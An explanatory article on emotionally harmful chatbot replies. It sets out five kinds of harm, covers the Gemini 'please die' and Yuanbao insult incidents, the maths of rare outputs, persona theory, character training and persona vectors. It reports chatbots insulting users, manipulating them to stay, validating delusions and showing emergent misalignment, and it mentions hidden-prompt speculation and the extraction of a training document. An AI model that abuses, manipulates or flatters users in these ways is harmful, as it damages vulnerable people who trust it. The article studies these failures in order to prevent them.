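# Abusive and emotionally harmful chatbot messages, and the limits of controlling persona and tone

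## Kinds of emotional harm and how a chatbot is built

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Well-known chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, which learn to produce text from vast amounts of human writing. People use them for help with homework and code, and many also talk to them about grief, loneliness and fear. Sometimes the replies are harmful. In November 2024, a student using Google's Gemini for homework got a reply that ended by telling the student to die. In early 2026, a user who asked Tencent's Yuanbao for help with code got insults. A companion app may answer a user's goodnight with a message reproaching them for leaving it alone. If someone suspects their neighbours of sending coded signals, a chatbot may confirm the suspicion and add further evidence for it.

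The homework reply was plainly abusive, but the goodnight message reads as affection, and the answer about the neighbours can be courteous throughout. Some of the difference comes from tone, the manner of a message (warm, curt, mocking, hostile) as distinct from its content. Some comes from persona, the character a model presents in a conversation, with its traits, values and way of speaking. The answer about the neighbours would be harmful in almost any tone and from almost any persona.

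### Five kinds of harm

Researchers have grouped these failures in several ways. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which draws on social media commentary about AI, puts toxic demeanour, dependence, grief over a lost companion persona and the validation of delusions into a single category of psychological distress. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) classifies failures by what happens to the user, such as a crossed boundary or a damaged self-image. These groupings work well for counting complaints, but sorting messages by what they do is more useful for preventing them. Sorted this way, there are five kinds.

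Hostility towards the user means insults, threats, contempt or scolding aimed at the person in the conversation. Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) define verbal aggression similarly, as direct and explicit abuse that includes yelling, insulting and belittling. Their collection, *AICompanionBench*, contains 2,123 conversations that users of the companion app Replika had posted on Reddit.

Manipulation is pressure on the user's feelings to get them to do something, such as stay, come back or pay. Ren and colleagues use the word only for covert tactics like emotional blackmail, and call open orders and demands "control". The two overlap in practice, and the five-part division counts both as manipulation. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a common form, "attachment reinforcement", in which the model presents the user's continued company as meeting its own emotional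 needs.

In displays of distress, a chatbot presents itself as despairing, frightened or full of self-loathing. These messages can upset readers or make them feel responsible, whether or not the chatbot feels anything. They are also hard to detect automatically. Akpinar and colleagues at Microsoft built detectors for eight risky behaviours and got their worst results on claims of emotion. The F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases and equals 1 for a perfect detector, stayed below 0.58 for these claims, while their best system averaged 0.79 over all eight behaviours. One likely reason is that stock polite phrases such as "I'm so sorry to hear that" are literally claims to have feelings.

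Harmful agreement occurs when a chatbot endorses a belief or plan that damages the user or someone else, such as a delusion, a user's belief that they are worthless, or a dangerous diet. It is the most severe form of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering users instead of telling the truth or serving their interests.

Coldness or dismissal means brushing off a user in distress, for example by changing the subject or giving only a phone number. It is the hardest of the five to judge from a transcript. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 110 people talk once a week for four weeks to a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Over the four weeks, the chatbot asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. When the distress came from within the user rather than from outside events, it also set more boundaries and referred users elsewhere more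 often. A referral may be exactly what a person in danger needs, but it may also feel dismissive, and the transcript alone does not show which it was.

Reducing one kind of emotional harm can increase another. Training a model to always be warm reduces hostility, but *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), a study of Replika, points out that uniformly positive replies can also be a problem, because good support in a risky situation moves between encouragement and setting limits. Pushing a model to set limits, however, risks making it cold.

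Akpinar and colleagues argue that a single affectionate or flattering line may be harmless even if a steady run of them is not, so they propose tracking how often a behaviour recurs instead of judging each message separately. They also leave out intention, which seems right because nobody can tell from a chat log whether a language model did anything deliberately. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025), a test set for manipulative AI behaviour, instead defines emotional harm as deliberately inflicted distress.

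### What a word filter can catch

The simplest safeguard is a word filter, a program that blocks any message containing a term on a list. It catches some hostility, such as slurs and common insults, but misses contempt in plain words ("no wonder your friends stopped calling"). It catches very little of the other four kinds of harm. A guilt-inducing farewell may contain no words more suspicious than "already" and "lonely". "Yes, you're right" can be harmless or terrible depending on what the user has just written, and a cold reply does harm through what it leaves out. A filter that blocked every mention of suicide would also block a message giving the number of a suicide crisis line.

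Even software that reads the whole conversation struggles. Ren and colleagues asked 20 language models to sort their Replika conversations into eight harmful categories and a harmless one. They measured precision, the share of the conversations a model put in a category that belonged there. The best model reached 92% on verbal aggression but 75% on manipulation, where no model reached 80%. Fifteen of the 20 also fell below 80% on verbal aggression. The share of harmless conversations wrongly flagged as harmful ranged from 3% to 90% across models. Some models flagged violence in a role-play scene in which the user pretended to be dragged away. The results may make the models look somewhat better than they are, because the one human annotator saw the models' predictions before settling the final labels.

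### How a reply is made

*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) distinguishes the language model, which produces text, from the chatbot, the conversational interface, which in older products ran on hand-written rules with no language model.

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. Given all the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, often 100,000 or more of them. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

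p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called temperature. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces a special token that ends the reply.

Suppose a model is choosing among only three tokens, with scores of 5, 3 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their chances are about 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the last token's chance to less than 0.005%, and raising it to 2 increases it to nearly 6%. An unlikely continuation therefore remains possible, and its probability depends partly on the operator's settings. Each chosen token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one. If a reply begins with a sneer, more sneering becomes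 more likely, because such texts usually continue that way.

Sampling is also why the same question can get different answers. Akpinar and colleagues had a model label each reply in their collection yes or no three times at a temperature of 0.6, and the three labels agreed in 86.8% of cases. A free-form reply of several hundred tokens can vary far more. In a heavily used service, even rare kinds of reply occur regularly. The title of United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives the volume of one service. If one reply in a million were vicious, a service of that size would send about 2,500 of them a day.

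Several layers set the probabilities or act on the resulting text. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in vast amounts of text from books, web pages and conversations, and so learns both cruel and comforting language. In post-training, developers use example dialogues and ratings of the model's answers to turn it into an assistant, aiming for a helpful default persona known as the Assistant. The system prompt, written by the developer or operator, comes before the user's messages and sets the model's role and manner. The conversation history, which is everything the user and the chatbot have written so far, goes back into the model at every turn. Memory adds notes or extracts from earlier conversations to a new one. Finally, a separate guard model checks messages and flags or blocks harmful ones.

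Pretraining and post-training change the model itself for every user. The system prompt, history and memory are only text given to the model, and they change which replies are likely within one conversation. A guard model doesn't change those likelihoods but acts on individual messages, so the difficulty that Ren and colleagues measured applies to it too. A bad reply can originate in any of these layers, and the user, who sees only the reply, usually can't tell which.

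### Assistants, companion apps and role-play platforms

Companies sell the same technology in three main forms. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot present the Assistant persona, and people use them mostly for information and work. Companion apps such as Replika and Nomi offer an ongoing relationship with one artificial character. Autonomy's *Me Myself and AI* (2025) lists human-like avatars, customisable personalities and long-term memory as their usual features. On role-play platforms, the largest of which is Character.AI, users browse characters made by other users or create one by writing its name, personality and rules of behaviour, so amateurs write much of the persona.

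*A Life of Its Own* (2026) notes that companions and assistants increasingly run on the same software, and concludes that a companion differs by its relational purpose and the settings that serve it. Marketing often states that purpose directly. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), which examines five companion apps, quotes store descriptions that offer a "Virtual Wife, or Loving Boyfriend". But people also get emotional support from general assistants, and according to *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), this often begins by accident in the middle of a practical task. The term companion chatbot therefore covers any chatbot that people design or use for friendship, romance or emotional support.

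Estimates of how many people do this depend heavily on the question asked. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February, found that 10% use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Among those who use chatbots at all, the shares are 20% and 8%. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from Elon University in May, counted 27% of internet-using US adults as "AI companion users". Its definition includes anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement, as two thirds of the group had. Only 32% of the group discussed their feelings with a chatbot and 20% turned to one when lonely. Those shares equal roughly 9% and 5% of internet-using adults, close to Pew's 10% and 4% of all US adults.

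The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports that 31% of regular language model users in Britain were using them for personal and emotional support in December 2025, a category that includes help with decisions.

Most of this happens in general assistants. In the Elon group, 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 8% had used Character.AI. In the same group, 17% had role-played situations they might face and 9% had used some chatbot for romantic chat. Gottfried and colleagues put Character.AI's users at 3% of US adults. Firm 2026 counts for dedicated companion apps are scarcer, but the Oxford researchers describe a small, notable minority who talk to AI characters on services such as Replika and Character.AI. Teenagers seem to use AI companions more. *Playing Games with My Heart* cites a 2025 survey of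 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in which 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% were regular users.

Emotional talk is a small share of the messages people send to assistants. United Nations University puts relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of ChatGPT messages in 2025 data, and games and role-play at 0.4%. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is still more than 45 million. Emotional talk is much more common on Character.AI. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 of its adult users in the United States. Only 11.8% named companionship as their main reason for using it, yet 51% described their chatbot in words like "friend" or "partner", and emotional or social support came up in 80.3% of the chat sessions that 237 of them donated. The users who donated chats may not be typical.

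The people most vulnerable to a bad reply are also among the most likely to ask a chatbot for help. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had sought help from it with their mental health, as had almost half of those in severe psychological distress. Asked about drawbacks, 35% of the Elon group said their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much, 27% said it seems to want to keep them talking, and only 4% said it hurts their feelings. The figure for agreement probably understates the problem, since people have little reason to complain when a chatbot confirms their delusions.

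## Insults that users did nothing to provoke

Hostility is the easiest of the five kinds of harm to recognise, but its best-known cases are hard to explain. The users had asked for ordinary help with coursework, code and a greeting image, and the companies have published little about what went wrong.

### Gemini's reply to a homework question

On 13 November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using Google's Gemini for coursework on ageing. The chat began with a question about how older adults can earn money after retirement, according to *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student*. Morales reports in *Gemini AI tells the user to die* that Gemini sent the threatening message after about 20 prompts. The last prompt was a set of true-or-false questions, including one about children who live with their grandparents.

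The reply ignored the questions. It opened with "This is for you, human. You and only you", called the reader "a burden on society" and "a stain on the universe", and ended with "Please die. Please." Reddy, whose sister was in the room, told CBS News (*Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*) that the message had scared him for more than a day. He had used Gemini several times before without trouble. A Reddit user who called the recipient their brother posted screenshots and a link to the whole conversation, so outsiders could read what came before the message.

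Google told CBS News that language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses", that this response broke its policies and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. "Non-sensical" is an odd word for a message that is grammatical, coherent and aimed at its reader, though unconnected with the question. Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'* quotes a statement on X in which Google described "an isolated incident specific to this conversation" and said it was working to stop people sharing or continuing the chat. Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot tells user to 'please die'* reports that Google's investigation found no systemic problem, but that the company could not rule out a malicious attempt to elicit the reply.

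Google did not answer CBS News' questions about whether a user could manipulate Gemini into such a response. Its quoted statements also don't explain what caused the message, what the fix was or why Gemini's safety filters didn't block it.

### Yuanbao's insults over code and a New Year greeting

Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao runs inside WeChat, and tens of millions of people use it every day. On 2 January 2026, a user with the handle Jianghan complained about it on the social network RedNote. Jianghan had asked for working code to fix an emoji feature that no longer responded to double-clicks, and the replies called the request stupid and told Jianghan to "get lost". Business Insider's *A popular Chinese chatbot told a user their coding request was 'stupid'* (2026) translates one reply as "If you want an emoji feature, go use a plugin yourself."

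Jianghan counted two outbursts within two hours and posted screenshots and a screen recording, according to The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026). Most reports trace the material to this one person, but TechNode's *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (2026) mentions several users.

Tencent apologised the next day and blamed "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output". Some readers suspected that an irritated employee had typed the replies, but Tencent said its logs showed no human involvement. *Tencent apologizes for rude AI* (Li, 2026) reports that the company also said the user had done nothing wrong to trigger the replies. Tencent promised an internal investigation. Yuanbao's users can choose between Tencent's own Hunyuan model and DeepSeek's R1, but in the quoted apologies Tencent did not identify the model involved or say how often such anomalies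 occur. The timing was awkward because six days earlier China's internet regulator had published draft rules against chatbots that insult people.

The next case came about six weeks later, on Chinese New Year's Eve. A man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a greeting image, then requested changes because he was unhappy with the results. Wallstreetcn's *Yuanbao AI insulted users on New Year's Eve, official apology* (2026) reports that he gave about five instructions in total and that, by his account, none contained a prohibited word or a suggestive phrase. The earlier images were poor but inoffensive. In the last one, Yuanbao replaced a wish for a smooth career with an obscenity about his mother.

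This time Tencent blamed abnormal output when processing "multi-turn" dialogue (conversations with several exchanges) and said it had urgently corrected the problem. It did not explain what had gone wrong between turns or whether the fault was the same as in January. It also did not say whether the obscenity came from the language model that handled the request or the software that drew the picture.

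### What a "rare" reply means at scale

Both companies described these outputs as exceptional. If one reply in 100 million were abusive and a service sent 2 billion replies a day, 20 users a day would receive abuse, or about 7,300 a year. Few of them would post a screenshot, so a company could face one public scandal a year while thousands of users had similar experiences.

Bad luck of this sort could explain a single outburst like Reddy's, but it is a poor explanation for Jianghan's two. Suppose every reply carried the same independent risk of one in 100 million, and Jianghan received 50 more replies after the first insult. The chance of a second insult among them would be about one in 2 million. A service that sent abuse to 20 users a day would produce such a pair roughly once in 270 years. A higher rate would make the pair less surprising, but at one reply in 10,000 the same service would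 send abuse to 200,000 users a day. Something about that conversation, or about the system during those two hours, probably raised the odds.

An average rate of abuse can hide the fact that a few inputs carry most of the risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the "elicitation probability" of each input, which is the chance that a reply to it shows a given behaviour. An average of one in 100 million could mean that every input carries that same risk, or that one input in 10 million has a 10% chance of drawing abuse and the rest are safe. On a service that handles 2 billion messages a day, about 20 users a day would receive abuse in either case, but in the second, anyone who repeated a dangerous input would receive abuse about one time in ten.

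There are hints that the Gemini conversation was of the dangerous kind. After the link spread, other people continued the chat. PPC Land's *Google's Gemini AI model generates harmful messages urging user self-harm* collects their posts from X, including one in which Gemini answered "But I don't want to" with drafts that again urged the user to die. Those drafts are weak evidence, because the model was continuing a text that already contained the original abuse. One user reported that the problem appeared "pretty often" when the input ended with a stray space, which would be stronger evidence if true. But the posts are second-hand, and it isn't clear which message this user was resending. PPC Land also contradicts itself on whether all three drafts were hostile or the third offered crisis resources.

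### Which explanations fit the transcripts

Calling an abusive reply an unlikely sample describes how the model produced it but doesn't explain why the model gave abuse even that much probability.

Training must be part of the explanation, since a model has to have learned the pattern somewhere. *Why is Gemini telling the user to die*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains two suggestions. One is that the chat resembled a science-fiction plot in which a machine endures repetitive questions until it loses its temper. The other is that Gemini was giving an example of verbal abuse, because some of the coursework dealt with abuse. The message opens by addressing a "human", which fits science fiction better, as a cruel carer would hardly use the word. Li cites an unnamed analyst who guessed that Yuanbao's model had picked up rude language from programmers' notes. That is plausible, but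 none of these proposals traces the words to a specific training text.

Measurements support the general idea that models retain hostile language from pretraining and that post-training reduces it but doesn't remove it. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) gave seven small open models harmless and toxic text fragments to continue. They scored the continuations with Perspective API, a Google tool that rates text for insults, threats and similar content. For two of the models, they compared the base version, which has had only pretraining, with an "instruct" version, which has also had post-training.

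| Model | Toxicity after harmless text | Toxicity after toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 20.33% | 98.75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 2.58% | 62.79% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 21.67% | 99.50% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 4.67% | 79.26% |

After harmless text, the instruct versions scored about eight times lower for Llama and nearly five times lower for Mistral. This is good evidence for the effect of post-training, but a poor guide to how often a commercial chatbot abuses someone. The paper loosely defines the percentages as an average toxicity score, so they don't count insulting replies, and after harmless text the separate scores for insults, threats and profanity all stayed below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models were also continuing fragments of text, not replying to a user. If 2.58% of replies were toxic, a service sending 2 billion a day would send more than 50 million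 toxic ones, far more than the public complaints about Gemini or Yuanbao suggest.

Stray text in the prompt is another possible cause of the Gemini message. Reddy's last message included question numbers, answer options and the word "Listen", which probably came from an audio button on the test page. A post on Google's developer forum, *Regarding viral post where gemini tells user to "please die*", argues that Gemini recognised from this stray text that the user was cheating and responded accordingly. That is conjecture. Students often paste untidy test pages into chatbots without receiving death wishes, so the stray text could at most have mattered in combination with something else.

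Accumulated context is the best-supported explanation. Reddy's outburst came after about 20 prompts. The obscene greeting came after several rounds of changes, and Tencent blamed it on multi-turn processing. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, had already turned hostile in long conversations in 2023. The right-hand column of the table also supports this explanation, since even an instruct model becomes far more toxic when the text before it is toxic. That could explain a second insult in a conversation but not the first, because none of the three users is known to have written anything hostile. Perhaps repeated requests for corrections resemble online exchanges in which a helper loses patience, but nobody has shown this for Yuanbao. Longer conversations also contain more replies, which makes a bad one more likely.

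A fault in the serving software, which passes messages between users and the model, is harder to assess. Such a fault could deliver one user's reply to another or corrupt the text on its way. Misdelivery is unlikely in Jianghan's case because the jibe about using a plugin was relevant to the question about an emoji feature. It is possible in Reddy's case, since the message had nothing to do with his question, but it would not explain why Gemini wrote the message at all. One of the X users cited by PPC Land found that waiting a little or switching accounts stopped the problem. A temporary fault, a repair by Google or chance could explain this. Neither company has reported a serving fault.

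The remaining explanation is a hidden instruction from the user. MSPoweruser's *Shocking Google Gemini response tells user to die* relays speculation that a malicious prompt reached Gemini through a Google Docs file or a Gem (a customised version of Gemini) without appearing in the shared conversation. Instructions can make a chatbot offensive, as happened with xAI's Grok in 2025, but Reddy denies having provoked the reply, and the visible prompts look like ordinary coursework. Google's remark that it could not rule out a malicious attempt is weak evidence for one. In Yuanbao's case, Tencent had the logs and an obvious interest in blaming the user, but it cleared the user.

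Google could distinguish between several of these explanations by generating the final reply to Reddy many thousands of times from the original conversation, then repeating this without the stray text, without the earlier turns, or with a space at the end. If abuse recurred only when the earlier turns were present, accumulated context would be the likely cause. If it never recurred, an unlikely sample or a temporary fault would be more plausible. Google has not reported such a test in its public statements.

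### Looking for one reply in 100 million

Testing before release can easily miss abuse this rare. If p is the share of replies that are abusive, the chance that n random samples all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one abusive reply, this must fall to 0.05, which gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If one reply in 100 million is abusive, a tester needs about 300 million samples to be likely to see one. A service that sends 2 billion replies a day reaches that number in under four hours, so its users would probably see an abusive reply on launch day. A more typical test of 10,000 replies that finds no abuse shows only that the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. At that service, this could still mean up to 600,000 abusive replies a day.

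Checking the samples is also difficult. If an automatic detector wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 1,000, it would raise 300,000 false alarms over 300 million replies, and a tester could expect to find about three real insults among them. Confirming a repair by random sampling takes just as much work, so outsiders cannot easily check Google's and Tencent's assurances.

Targeted searches can find abuse with fewer samples when the risk is concentrated in particular conversations. If a conversation has a 10% chance of drawing abuse, a tester who starts from it needs only about 30 samples to be fairly sure of seeing it. Testers can look for such conversations by recreating the circumstances of known incidents, such as long exchanges, repeated corrections and badly pasted text, or by having another model write large numbers of likely triggers. A developer can also avoid much of the sampling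 by using the model's token probabilities to calculate how likely a reply is to begin with a given insult, even when that probability is as low as one in a billion. However, each calculation covers only one wording, and insults can be worded in a great many ways.

Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities, the probability that each input produces a given failure, to predict failures that a small test is unlikely to contain. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and find that the highest score among n inputs tends to rise linearly with log n. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to larger numbers of inputs. When they forecast from 900 harmful requests to 90,000, 86% of the predictions fell within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method also worked on multiple-choice tests of how Claude 3.5 Sonnet behaved under ordinary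 system prompts for fields such as sales and medicine. None of these experiments measured insults, and none covered more than a thousandfold increase, whereas going from 1,000 test inputs to 2 billion daily replies is a 2-million-fold increase.

The method also assumes that test inputs resemble real ones. A developer who tests only single, tidy questions would learn little about how a chatbot behaves when a user asks for the fifth revision of a greeting image. Jones and colleagues point out that targeted searches have errors too, since an optimised search can find inputs too strange for any user to send and can miss real dangers by looking in the wrong place. Even a perfect search for dangerous inputs would miss some risks, because in their experiments the total risk could be high when no single input was especially likely to cause a failure.

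## Where a chatbot's character and tone come from

The insults from Gemini and Yuanbao read as if a particular sort of person had written them. Research on how models learn to write as different characters helps explain why a chatbot's default character is usually polite and why the model can still write as other characters.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) names and states more fully an idea that researchers had discussed for years. To predict the next line of a novel or a forum argument, a model has to keep track of who is speaking and what that person wants. Pretraining therefore teaches it to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional villains and science-fiction robots. Post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a chatbot user is talking to something like a character in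 a story that the model is writing.

A character can change its tone without becoming a different character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives the example of someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends but still has a single persona, because the situation explains the difference.

Under the persona selection model, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Suppose a model starts with a 70% probability that the Assistant is patient and 30% that it is irritable. A patient Assistant would answer a tiresome request politely 95% of the time, and an irritable one 50% of the time. Training on one polite answer raises the probability that the Assistant is patient to about 82%, and training on ten raises it to 99.93%.

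The probability of the irritable helper never quite falls to zero, and a conversation can raise it again. In an illustrative calculation, the irritable helper is ten times as likely as the patient one to be curt (50% against 5%), so three curt replies in a row would raise its probability from 0.07% to about 41%. This would fit Yuanbao's second insult to Jianghan. However, Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence fully supports treating training purely as updating probabilities.

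Some of their evidence comes from training that has surprisingly broad effects. A model trained to slip security holes into code may start to express a desire to harm people, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Training on the same code does not have this broad effect if the user in the training examples asks for insecure code. This makes sense if the model is learning about a character, since writing insecure code unasked looks malicious, while writing it on request is obedient. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model that it was Pangolin, it responded in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

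Chatbots also talk about themselves in ways that make more sense for a human character. Claude Sonnet 4.5, explaining why people crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors". Gemini models sometimes express extreme distress over difficult coding tasks, and some of their emotional outbursts seem to make their work worse. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly reward emotional language. Such language most likely comes from human writing, where people often say when they are struggling.

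The most direct evidence comes from the models' internal activity. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, researchers found a pattern of activity that strongly controls emergent misalignment, and the same pattern is active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers can detect emotion from the activations of base models as accurately as from those of their post-trained versions. This suggests that post-training reuses an existing representation of emotion. Marks and colleagues warn, however, that current tools may find reused representations more easily than new ones, which would make the evidence for their theory look stronger than it is. Most of the findings also predate their essay, so the theory explains them after the fact and has not yet passed many tests of its predictions.

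### What the persona selection model may leave out

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. One extreme is the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, in which the model has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. The other is the "operating system" view, in which the model only runs the simulation and any goals belong to the simulated character.

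The "router" view lies between the two and is the most relevant to companion chatbots. If a developer trains a model to keep users engaged, the model might develop a simple mechanism that switches between personas until one holds the user's attention. The switching would then favor engagement even if no persona had that aim, so someone who studied only a persona's apparent motives would miss the source of the pressure to stay engaged.

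Experiments with unusual prompts give mixed evidence on whether a chatbot contains a hidden agent with steady goals. When Marks and colleagues left the usual chat formatting out of a request for a poem about cats, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, much as a base model would. This is evidence against such an agent. But they also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message in which a coin flip would decide whether the user asked for help with a harmless probability problem or with mass poisoning. The model gave 88% probability to the coin result that led to the harmless request and 1% to the other. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model usually stayed near 50%. The Assistant's preferences evidently affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing.

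Post-training also seems to add abilities that are hard to describe as choosing a character. According to *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), some post-trained models can recognise their own writing out of context, while base models cannot.

The essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model as roughly true for now but doubts that it will stay true. A model that reasons before answering may produce several candidate answers, compare them and pick the best. A persona can influence which candidates appear and which one is chosen, but the process that generates and compares them is not itself a persona. The essay argues that if developers keep rewarding success at ever harder tasks, the model will have to go beyond any character in its training text. The essay is mainly about superintelligence, so it is less relevant to why a current chatbot is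 rude. Marks and colleagues agree that much larger post-training could weaken their account, but they saw no sign of this during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

### How developers write and train a character

Developers call the deliberate shaping of a chatbot's persona "character training". *Large language models as actors* (2025) quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert's definition, in which character training shapes a model's traits "in the manner of its response, rather than the content". In practice, manner and content are hard to separate, because a persona that never disappoints anyone will also end up agreeing with falsehoods.

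The simplest method is to train on example conversations. The developer collects dialogues with good replies and adjusts the model to make those replies more probable. If the replies to angry users are calm, the model learns to respond calmly to anger, even if no example mentions calmness.

Preference training uses comparisons instead. A person or another model reads two replies to the same message and picks the better one. In the classic version, the developer trains a separate reward model to give each reply a score r, so that the scores predict the choices:

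P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If a frank but kind reply scores 2 and a curt one scores 0.5, the formula predicts that raters will choose the kind reply about 82% of the time. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Both methods teach the chatbot to write the kind of replies raters prefer, including flattering ones if raters favour them.

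Developers describe the character they want in written specifications. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* traces how Anthropic's use of them changed. Anthropic's first constitution, in 2022, was a list of principles. During training, the model criticised and rewrote its own answers using a principle sampled from the list, and was then trained on the improved answers. In late 2025, Claude models began describing a "soul document" that Anthropic had never announced, and a researcher extracted long passages of it from a model. Anthropic confirmed that it had trained models on the document, which explains who Claude should be and why.

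In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. According to the announcement, "Claude's new constitution", the document replaces standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Under the constitution, Claude may give blunt feedback to users who ask for it, but should refuse operator instructions to degrade users against their will. Marks and colleagues see the constitution partly as an attempt to create a new kind of character for the model to draw on, because so many fictional machines are bad role models.

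OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In its summary of an earlier version, OpenAI asked for a warm, empathetic default style and for critical feedback when appropriate. Both companies want a chatbot that is friendly but willing to disagree. Whether they get one depends on training, because a specification has no effect until the developer turns it into examples, ratings or text for the model to learn from.

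Suppressing an unwanted tone may also have side effects. Marks and colleagues suspect that a model penalised for every expression of frustration might learn to portray an Assistant that is frustrated and hides it, though they have not shown that this happens. Another approach is to change the pretraining text, which the model is trained on before it becomes an assistant. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to this text made the finished assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of badly behaved AI made it behave worse. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* gives a reason to intervene this early. If post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, the Assistant may inherit values that nobody chose.

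### Extracting a persona vector

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced a way to find persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used a version of the method on four traits, including impoliteness, in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*.

The researcher first writes some instructions to show the trait and others to show its opposite. For impoliteness, one instruction might be "Your responses should be impolite or harsh", and its opposite would tell the model to be respectful. The model then answers the same questions under both sets of instructions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues combined 20 questions with five wordings of the instruction, which gave 100 replies for each persona. A second model scored the replies from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers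 discarded those that failed on either.

For every remaining reply x, the researcher records the activations at one layer of the model and averages them over the reply's tokens. This gives a single list of numbers, h(x). The persona vector is the average for the n₊ replies with the trait minus the average for the n₋ replies without it:

v = (1/n₊) Σ h(x₊) − (1/n₋) Σ h(x₋)

Real layers have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two rude replies have activations of (4, 5) and (6, 7), and two polite replies have (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), and subtracting the second from the first gives the vector for impoliteness, (3, 4). The subtraction removes what the two sets share, such as the topics of the questions and the use of English. It leaves the difference in manner and any other differences between the sets. If the rude replies were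 also shorter, the vector would partly reflect brevity.

### Monitoring and steering with the vector

To monitor a trait, a developer measures how far a new reply's activations, h, lie along the vector, v. The formula is h·v/|v|, where |v| is the vector's length, here 5. In the example, the average polite reply scores 2.8 and the average rude one 7.8. A new reply with activations of (4, 4) scores 5.6, slightly closer to the rude average. Unlike a word filter, this measurement might detect contempt expressed in ordinary words, but the developer has to decide what score should trigger an alert. Developers can also use these scores to check whether further training is changing a model's character.

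Steering changes the model's activations as it writes, replacing h with h + αv at each token, where α sets the strength. With α = 0.5, the average polite reply in the example moves from (2, 2) to (3.5, 4), halfway to the rude average. A negative α moves the activations in the opposite direction. The model then computes its next token from the altered activations, so its wording changes without any change to its prompt or training.

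Moskvoretskii and colleagues used steering to test when traits form. They took vectors from 17 stages in the pretraining of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and applied them to the finished assistant. Persona vectors began to appear within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and early ones could still steer the assistant, although humour barely emerged even by the end. The vector for impoliteness weakened after training on example conversations, but those for evil and sycophancy weakened only after preference training. This supports the persona selection model, in which post-training strengthens or weakens existing characters. It also suggests that polite examples can reduce rudeness but have little effect on flattery or malice.

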